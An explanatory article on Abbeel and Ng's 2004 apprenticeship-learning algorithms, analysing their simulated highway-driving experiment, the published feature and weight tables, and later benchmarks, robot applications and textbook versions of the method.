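The simulated car travelled along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), faster than all the other cars. Three actions steered it smoothly into the left, middle or right lane, and two made it drive beside the road on the left or the right. Since the car could not slow down, leaving the road was sometimes the only way to avoid a collision.

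Five of the 15 features recorded the car's position, with one for each lane and one for each side of the road. The other ten recorded the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to a whole number of car lengths from −7 to +2, where 0 meant a collision.

These features cover only some of the considerations that Abbeel and Ng listed when explaining why a driving reward is hard to write. A reward can favour a lane or a safe distance, but it can't penalize frequent lane changes, because every feature describes the car's situation at a single moment. A learned driver could therefore weave between lanes without losing reward under any reward function the algorithm can express. Haug and colleagues also use driving as an example of mismatched features, in which a human driver may think in high-level terms while the car has only distance sensors and cameras. Nobody can calculate the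 teaching risk for the 2004 demonstrations, because the driver's true weights are unknown.

One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles:

| Style | How the demonstrator drove |
|---|---|
| 1. Nice | Avoided collisions above all, and otherwise preferred the right lane, then the middle, then the left, then off-road |
| 2. Nasty | Hit as many cars as possible |
| 3. Right lane nice | Stayed in the right lane but left the road to avoid cars |
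| 4. Right lane nasty | Drove off the road on the right but returned to the right lane to hit cars |
| 5. Middle lane | Stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars |

The simulator ran at ten steps per second, so each demonstration of 1,200 samples lasted two minutes, although course slides from the University of Toronto give the length as one minute. The slides show the demonstrator in a "training world" and the learned policy in a separate "testing world".

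For each set of weights, the solver found a policy in a discretized version of the simulator. Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations for each driving style, then selected one policy per style by inspection.

### Judging the driving by eye

Abbeel and Ng reported that the algorithm at least qualitatively reproduced the demonstrated style in every case. They could not measure success by reward because none of the five styles had an explicit reward function. The main evidence is a set of videos posted on a Stanford web page as illustrations of the algorithm.

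The choice of styles strengthens this evidence. A program with a built-in tendency towards sensible driving would fail to reproduce the nasty style, and one that always drove in the right lane would fail to reproduce the fifth. Because the features and the simulator stayed the same, the differences in behaviour had to come from the demonstrations and the final choice of policy.

That choice is also the main weakness, because the people who selected each policy knew which style they wanted and had up to 31 policies to choose from. Abbeel and Ng did not report how many of these policies drove in the right style, or whether outside viewers could match the learned driving to the demonstrations. They also did not compare their highway results with behaviour cloning, the method apprenticeship learning was meant to improve on.

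Abbeel and Ng selected a single policy for each driving style, so the experiment did not test the mixture of policies that the theoretical guarantee covers. They also did not report the final distance t for any style. The demonstrations all came from one driver, who was also one of the algorithm's designers, so the results do not show how well the method works when different people drive in what they consider the same style.

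### How closely the features match

Abbeel and Ng published six of the 15 feature values for each demonstration and each selected policy:

| Style | Driver | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nice | Expert | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| | Learned | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
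| 2. Nasty | Expert | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| | Learned | 0.1332 | 0.0000 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
| 3. Right lane nice | Expert | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.7058 | 0.2908 |
| | Learned | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7447 | 0.2554 |
| 4. Right lane nasty | Expert | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.2908 | 0.7058 |
| | Learned | 0.0569 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.2666 | 0.7334 |
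| 5. Middle lane | Expert | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Learned | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

Every expert value is a multiple of 1/1200, up to rounding. The nice driver, for example, spent 718 of the 1,200 samples in the right lane and 79 off the road on the right. Discounted totals would not normally produce such fractions, so the values appear to be undiscounted shares of driving time. This is a sensible way to use one long recording, because discounting with γ = 0.99 would give the first ten seconds 63% of the weight.

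The paper contains no overall measure of fit, but the printed values are enough to calculate one. The distances below are calculations from the table, not results that Abbeel and Ng reported:

| Style | Distance over the six features | Largest difference on one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nice | 0.051 | 0.042 (left lane) |
| 2. Nasty | 0.187 | 0.147 (middle lane) |
| 3. Right lane nice | 0.053 | 0.039 (right lane) |
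| 4. Right lane nasty | 0.037 | 0.028 (off-road right) |
| 5. Middle lane | 0.006 | 0.006 (collision) |

The distances over all 15 features are at least as large as those over the six printed features. If only these six affect the reward, the last column also gives the largest loss in average reward per step under any admissible weights.

The match is by far the worst for the nasty style. The learned driver spends 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the expert's 47%, and makes up most of the difference in the right lane. But it is in collision 13.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the expert, so it may have been the better driver if the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. Someone choosing a policy by eye could reasonably prefer it to one that matched the lane shares more closely.

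The middle-lane style gives a rough idea of how much collision shares could differ by chance. Both drivers always stay in the middle lane at the same fixed speed, so their collisions depend only on the traffic, yet their collision shares differ by 0.0058. The difference of 0.0165 in the nasty style is nearly three times as large, but it comes from a single two-minute drive.

The theorem on sample size gives no useful bound for so little data. For a single demonstration, 15 features and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the normalized distance is at most 13.9, while no two vectors of 15 shares can be more than 3.9 apart. Samples taken a tenth of a second apart are far from independent. The nice driver's 79 samples off the road amount to 7.9 seconds, which may have included only a few manoeuvres, and a second drive could have given a noticeably different share. Abbeel and Ng did not repeat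 any demonstration, so there is no way to tell whether a distance of 0.05 is larger than the driver's own variation between drives.

The table also gives the same expert shares for styles 3 and 4, except that the values for the right lane and off-road right, 847 and 349 samples, are swapped. Two separate drives by hand would rarely agree to a tenth of a second. The match could be due to a copying error or to some link between the two recordings that the paper does not describe. The learned values do not have this symmetry.

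### Reading the driving weights

Abbeel and Ng also printed the weights that produced each selected policy:

| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| 2. Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| 3. Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
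| 4. Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| 5. Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The five position weights in each row add up to zero, to within 0.0001, because exactly one position feature equals 1 at any moment. The expert's five shares therefore sum to 1, and so do those of any mixture of policies. Both versions of the algorithm set the position weights in proportion to the expert's shares minus a mixture's shares, so the weights must sum to zero.

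For the same reason, only the differences between position weights affect behaviour. Adding 0.05 to all five would give the car an extra 0.05 of reward at every step wherever it drove, so the best policy would stay the same.

Abbeel and Ng cite the nice style's negative rewards for collisions and for driving off the road as evidence that the weights make intuitive sense. The order of the weights also supports this: the right lane has the highest weight, followed by the middle lane, the left lane and the two sides of the road, as the demonstrator intended. But the weights for the middle and left lanes differ by only 0.0001, which is too small to support a preference.

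The trade-off with collisions is less convincing. Driving off the road on the right instead of in the right lane lowers the reward by 0.0353 per step, so three steps off the road lower it more than one step of collision, which lowers it by 0.0767. A driver whose highest priority is to avoid collisions would be unlikely to accept that trade-off, although the nine distance weights missing from the table could change the calculation.

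Other differences come from the policies the algorithm had already found. The nasty expert never left the road on either side, but the weight for the left side is −0.1098 and the weight for the right side is −0.0056. The demonstration contains no reason for this roughly 20-fold difference, so the mixture that the algorithm compared with the expert must have spent more time off the road on the left. As with the triangle, the weights need not be those of the expert's reward.

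In the fourth style, the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the right side of the road, and collisions add 0.1079. The learned policy spends 73% of its time off the road and earns an average of 0.063 per step under the six printed weights. Under the same weights, a car that never left the right lane would earn at least 0.065, since it would hit at least as many cars there as the learned policy does. Either the missing distance weights make the right lane less attractive when there is no car to hit, or the discretized solver failed to find the better policy.

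Abbeel and Ng did not state whether max-margin or projection produced the table, and the printed weights are not enough to tell. Max-margin weights have length 1 over all 15 features. The six weights printed for the middle-lane style have length 0.999, which is consistent with max-margin, but those for the other styles have lengths between 0.09 and 0.27. If max-margin produced these, the nine missing features account for 93% to 99% of the squared length, and the printed weights summarize the reward poorly.

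Each projection weight is the expert's total minus the current point's total. Totals cannot be negative, so on the scale of the printed shares, no weight could exceed the expert's own share. The collision weights for the second and fourth styles are larger than that, at 0.2340 against a share of 0.1167 and 0.1079 against 0.0600. Projection could still have produced them if the algorithm used discounted totals or another scale, so the table is not evidence for one version over the other.

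## Later tests and uses of the two algorithms

Other researchers mostly ran the 2004 method as a baseline for their own methods, usually on versions of the highway game. How well it did in these tests depended heavily on the expert, the features and which output they scored.

### Learning from a bad driver

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, built a driving game like Abbeel and Ng's to see what a learner does when the expert is poor. The car had three speeds and drove through random traffic on a three-lane highway. The game had three features, and a higher value was better on each. The first was 0 while the car touched another car and 1/2 otherwise, the second was 0 on the grass and 1/2 on the road, and the third rose with speed from 1/2 to 1.

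They used two experts. The fast one drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions, while the bad one drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
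| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced every printed figure, faults included, as Abbeel and Ng had promised. Its weights are the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. When the learner crashes less often than the expert, its no-collision total is higher, so that feature's weight becomes negative and the solver earns reward by crashing.

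The same thing happens in the triangle if the expert wastes 10% of its episodes on C, which puts its totals at (0.54, 0.36). A max-margin run that starts with "go to A" adds "go to B" next. The mixture nearest the expert then goes to A 59% of the time and to B 41%, and its totals are 0.05 higher than the expert's on both features. Under the true weights, the mixture earns 0.5 and the expert earns 0.45. But the next weights are (−0.707, −0.707), and the best response to them is to go to C. Unless the tolerance is above 0.071, the run continues until the learner also goes to C in 10% of its episodes.

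Syed and Schapire prevent this by allowing only non-negative weights that sum to 1 and choosing the mixture with the largest guaranteed advantage under them. In the triangle, this is the same mixture of 59% A and 41% B. It is ahead of the expert by 0.05 on each feature and therefore by 0.05 under every allowed reward. No allowed reward penalizes the learner for collecting too much of a feature, so it has no reason to move back towards C. If the user is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, they recommend including its negative as well. A gain on one copy is then a loss on the other, so the guaranteed advantage falls to zero and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert.

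The algorithm has the same two computationally intensive steps as the 2004 loop, solving for a policy and measuring it. It starts with equal weights. After finding each policy, it multiplies every feature's weight by a factor that shrinks the more the policy exceeds the expert on that feature, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. At the end it gives all the policies it found equal probability, so it needs no quadratic program.

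The learner did better with the fast expert than the theory guarantees. No driver can go faster than that expert, so if only speed mattered, the learner could at best match it. The theory therefore guarantees no improvement, but collisions still fell by more than half. A likely reason is that the solver steers around other cars whenever the no-collision feature has any positive weight and doing so doesn't slow the car.

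The demonstrations seem to have contributed little to the improvement with the bad expert. Syed and Schapire also ran their method with no expert, by setting the expert's totals to zero, and again got medium speed, no collisions and no driving off the road. The signs of the features already encoded what the learner knew about good driving. The test was also small, with three features and a single figure for each result, and no measure of the spread between runs.

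### A highway with many irrelevant features

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a much harder version of the highway task. The car could drive at speeds from 1 to 4, and the learner received a large set of candidate features, many of them irrelevant. The "lawful" expert drove fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" expert drove fast except near police cars. Each method was trained on one stretch of highway and tested on another.

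Their own method, FIRL, builds new features by joining existing ones with a logical "and", such as "in the right lane and at speed 3", and keeps only those that help explain the expert. They compared it with the 2004 method and with Maximum Margin Planning (MMP), which also learns one weight per feature. They also compared it with MMPBoost, which extends MMP by training small decision trees to tell the expert's states from those of the current best policy, and uses the trees as extra features. They ran MMPBoost with all the features at the start, and also with only one.

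| Method | Wrong actions, lawful | Distance to expert, lawful | Average speed, lawful | Distance to expert, outlaw | Average speed, outlaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost, started from a lane feature | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 0.067 | 1.795 |
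| MMPBoost, all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 0.184 | 1.053 |

The distances are between feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm is designed to reduce this distance. Yet its distance was only 8% below the random baseline's for the lawful expert and 11% below for the outlaw. MMP's distances were about half the baseline's, and FIRL's were 89% and 85% lower, respectively. The car trained with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm drove at close to the minimum speed almost all the time, while the experts averaged more than twice that speed.

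Part of the difficulty is that neither expert's preference is linear in separate speed and lane features. Suppose that driving fast is worth 1 outside the right lane and −1 inside it, and that driving slowly is worth 0 everywhere. A reward that adds a lane term to a speed term must give speed the same bonus in every lane. The closest such reward gives speed no bonus and is wrong by 0.5 in all four cases. With this error (e = 0.5) and γ = 0.99, the term in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that allows for a reward that isn't quite linear is 100, which is far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

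Irrelevant features also distort the weight vector. Suppose the learner differs from the expert by 0.2 on one feature that matters and, by chance, by 0.03 on each of 100 features that don't. The chance differences have a combined length of 0.03 · √100 = 0.3, so they make up 69% of the squared length of the weight vector. The solver then optimizes in large part for coincidences on the training road, which may not recur on a new one.

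Levine and colleagues blame the same distractors for the poor results of MMPBoost, which can add features but does not remove any. When it started with all the features, its car drove only a short distance before slowing to speed 1. When it started with the speed feature alone, the lawful version matched the expert's average speed exactly, but partly by speeding in the right lane, and the outlaw version often sped past police cars. Starting with the middle-lane feature gave average speeds between those of the other two starts, and the lawful car eventually slowed to speed 1 for good. Average speed is a poor measure of success on this task, because a designer who used it to judge these policies would have picked the wrong one.

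The comparison provides little evidence about how the 2004 method performs with a short list of relevant features, which Abbeel and Ng assumed the user would supply. The researchers who ran it had developed FIRL themselves, and the task suited their method. The test also used a new stretch of highway, while the 2004 guarantee covers only the decision process in which the learner was trained. Still, a user who supplies every available measurement to avoid choosing features will probably get poor results.

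### Scoring a reward instead of a mixture

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) tested the projection method again, on a similar highway and on a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects. In the grid, a state was good if it was within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, and bad if it was near only the first. There were 128 yes-or-no features with two colours, half of them irrelevant, and 768 with twelve colours. The paper's new method, GPIRL, learned both a nonlinear function of the features and how relevant each feature was.

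GPIRL, FIRL and the maximum-entropy method consistently did better than the projection method, Syed and Schapire's method, and MMP. Levine and colleagues therefore left the weaker methods out of their graphs and put the results for those methods in supplementary tables. They acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and expect the maximum-entropy method to do about as well as GPIRL when good linear features are available.

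The maximum-entropy method also used a linear reward and still did better than the projection method, so linearity can't be the whole explanation. The maximum-entropy method had one advantage in the synthetic tests, because the demonstrations came from the same noisy-expert model that it assumes.

The scoring may also have hurt the projection method. Levine and colleagues computed the best deterministic policy for the reward each method had learned, then measured how much true reward that policy lost. This is a sensible test for a method meant to recover a reward, but the 2004 algorithm outputs a mixture of policies, and its final weights describe only the remaining difference between that mixture and the expert.

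In the triangle example with the careless expert, testing the mixture and testing the learned reward give very different scores. With a tolerance of 0.1, the max-margin run from A stops at a mixture of 59% A and 41% B, which earns 0.5, more than the expert. The run's final weights are (−0.707, −0.707), and the best policy for those weights always goes to C and earns nothing.

Levine and colleagues also tested each learned reward on four new random environments, because a reward, unlike most lists of policies, can be reused in a new environment. With binary features, GPIRL did only modestly better than earlier methods on the training highways but much better on new ones.

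### Robots and patient records

In the best-documented use on a physical machine, what the car learned had to transfer to a new environment. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, taught a robotic car to cross a parking lot from a few demonstrated drives. The planner had to balance several costs, including sharp curves, leaving the lanes, reversing, and switching between forward and reverse, and the learner inferred the trade-offs from the demonstrations. The car then received a map of a different lot, with a starting point and a destination, and planned its own path using the learned weights. Demonstrators drove neatly, sloppily or with a willingness to reverse, and each style called for a different balance of costs.

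The parking planner took the linear reward and the idea of fitting its weights to demonstrations from the 2004 work. The 2004 guarantee does not cover the planner, because the planner did not act through a mixed policy and used its weights in new lots.

Kolter, Abbeel and Ng applied the same idea to a four-legged robot in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* (2008). Someone demonstrated a path across a piece of training terrain, and the learner found weights for 25 features; these weights were again the useful result.

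Abbeel's papers from those years also include work on helicopter aerobatics and on landing by autorotation, or descending without engine power. These papers are weaker evidence for the 2004 algorithms than they appear to be from their shared label, "apprenticeship learning", because at the time the term also covered learning from an expert's demonstrations how a system responds to its controls. A helicopter can fly well because its dynamics model is good, even if nobody used the max-margin or projection algorithm to set its reward.

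Among the applications to recorded data, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's study of sepsis patients, described earlier, stayed closest to the original procedure, because it kept the max-margin weight update and solved for a new policy after each update. The study used existing records, so no patient received a dose that the algorithm chose.

### Textbooks, benchmarks and theory

By 2014 the highway game had become a standard benchmark, but comparisons on it no longer always included the 2004 algorithms. *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) used the highway game and 100 random decision processes but ran neither 2004 algorithm. It compared its method with newer ones that learn from recorded transitions and don't solve a decision process in every iteration.

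When the only data were the expert's own drives, the batch solver failed to converge, so the methods that first learn a reward performed badly. On the highway, adding 100 random drives of ten steps each was enough for the solver to find good policies. The 2004 loop would have the same shortage of data in every iteration, because it calls its solver each time.

Developers of self-driving cars still tune the scores of candidate manoeuvres by hand, and a change that improves one behaviour often worsens another. Planners that learn these scores from human driving can use maximum entropy methods instead of the 2004 max-margin and projection algorithms.

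The max-margin version is still taught. Gammelli and colleagues present it step by step in their 2026 robotics textbook as the first of three popular methods of inverse reinforcement learning, before MMP and maximum entropy. Unlike the original, their version ends by returning the single listed policy that best matches the expert. In the triangle, that policy is "go to A", which is still 0.566 from the expert when t is 0. A student who programs the textbook version may therefore see the stopping test succeed but still get a policy far outside the tolerance, a problem that returning the mixture fixes.

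The textbook also warns that the quadratic program can return w = 0 and t = 0 when the expert is imperfect. This is a defect only if the goal is to recover a reward function.

MMP is the textbook's remedy. It chooses w and a slack variable ξ to

minimize ‖w‖₂² + κξ subject to w·μE ≥ w·μⱼ + mⱼ − ξ for every policy j on the list,

where κ sets the price of slack and mⱼ measures how much policy j differs from the expert. The slack lets the expert fall short of the required lead. In the triangle, slack alone isn't enough. If mⱼ is 1 for all three policies, the careless expert still gets w = 0, because no weights put it ahead of all of them.

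The result depends on the margins differing between policies. Let mⱼ be the share of episodes in which the expert does something other than policy j, which is 0.46 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.90 for C. With a κ of at least 1.7, the best weights are (0.44, 0.26). Both are positive, so the reward correctly ranks C last, although it ranks A above B when the true weights are equal. Because C has the largest margin, the program puts the most emphasis on separating the expert from C, which the expert rarely chooses.

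Theorists also continue to build on the 2004 loop. Zahavy and colleagues started from it in their work on Frank-Wolfe methods and convex objectives, and Ambainis and Lim based their 2025 quantum algorithm on it. The quantum algorithm assumes that a quantum computer can query the decision process about many states and actions in superposition. A simulator might one day allow such queries, but a car driving in traffic can't. Ambainis and Lim's paper gives bounds but no experiments.

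There is no evidence that anyone runs either algorithm in a deployed system in 2026. The parking planner was a research project that kept only part of the procedure, and the sepsis study used old records.

### When a run goes wrong

These cases, together with the behaviour of the triangle, suggest where to look when a run disappoints.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| t levels off, and the best response scores below the expert under the current weights | The estimated target is out of reach, or the solver fell short | Give the solver more time, then collect more demonstrations |
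| t shrinks ever more slowly in a projection run, and old policies return | Zigzag between a few policies | Solve the nearest-point program over the list |
| Weights jump while t keeps falling | Normal: the newest policy supplied what was missing | Continue |
| Weights jump while t is close to the measurement error | The direction of w is mostly noise | Stop, or measure the policies more accurately |
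| One policy on the list looks unlike the expert | It is the best response to temporary weights | Judge the mixture, or pick another policy |
| t is small, but the mixture looks unlike the expert | A feature, or a combination of features, is missing | Add it, for example "fast in the right lane" |
| The learner copies the expert's faults | Feature matching does this by design | Fix the signs of features known to be good or bad |
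| The learned reward fails in a new place | Irrelevant features gained weight by chance | Remove them and repeat the run |

Measurement error alone can cause large swings in the weights late in a run, when the difference between expert and mixture is small. If that difference has length t, an error of size η perpendicular to it turns the weights by an angle whose tangent is η/t. An error of 0.02 turns them by less than 3 degrees when t is 0.4, but by 45 degrees when t is 0.02.

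A user can separate the two causes in the table's first row by creating an artificial expert, as in the 2004 gridworld. The user picks some reward weights, solves for a policy and gives the learner that policy's measured totals as the target. A mixture can match this target to within measurement error because a known policy produced it. If t still levels off well above that error and the best response scores below the artificial expert, the solver is causing the problem. If the artificial run succeeds, the real demonstrations are the more likely cause.
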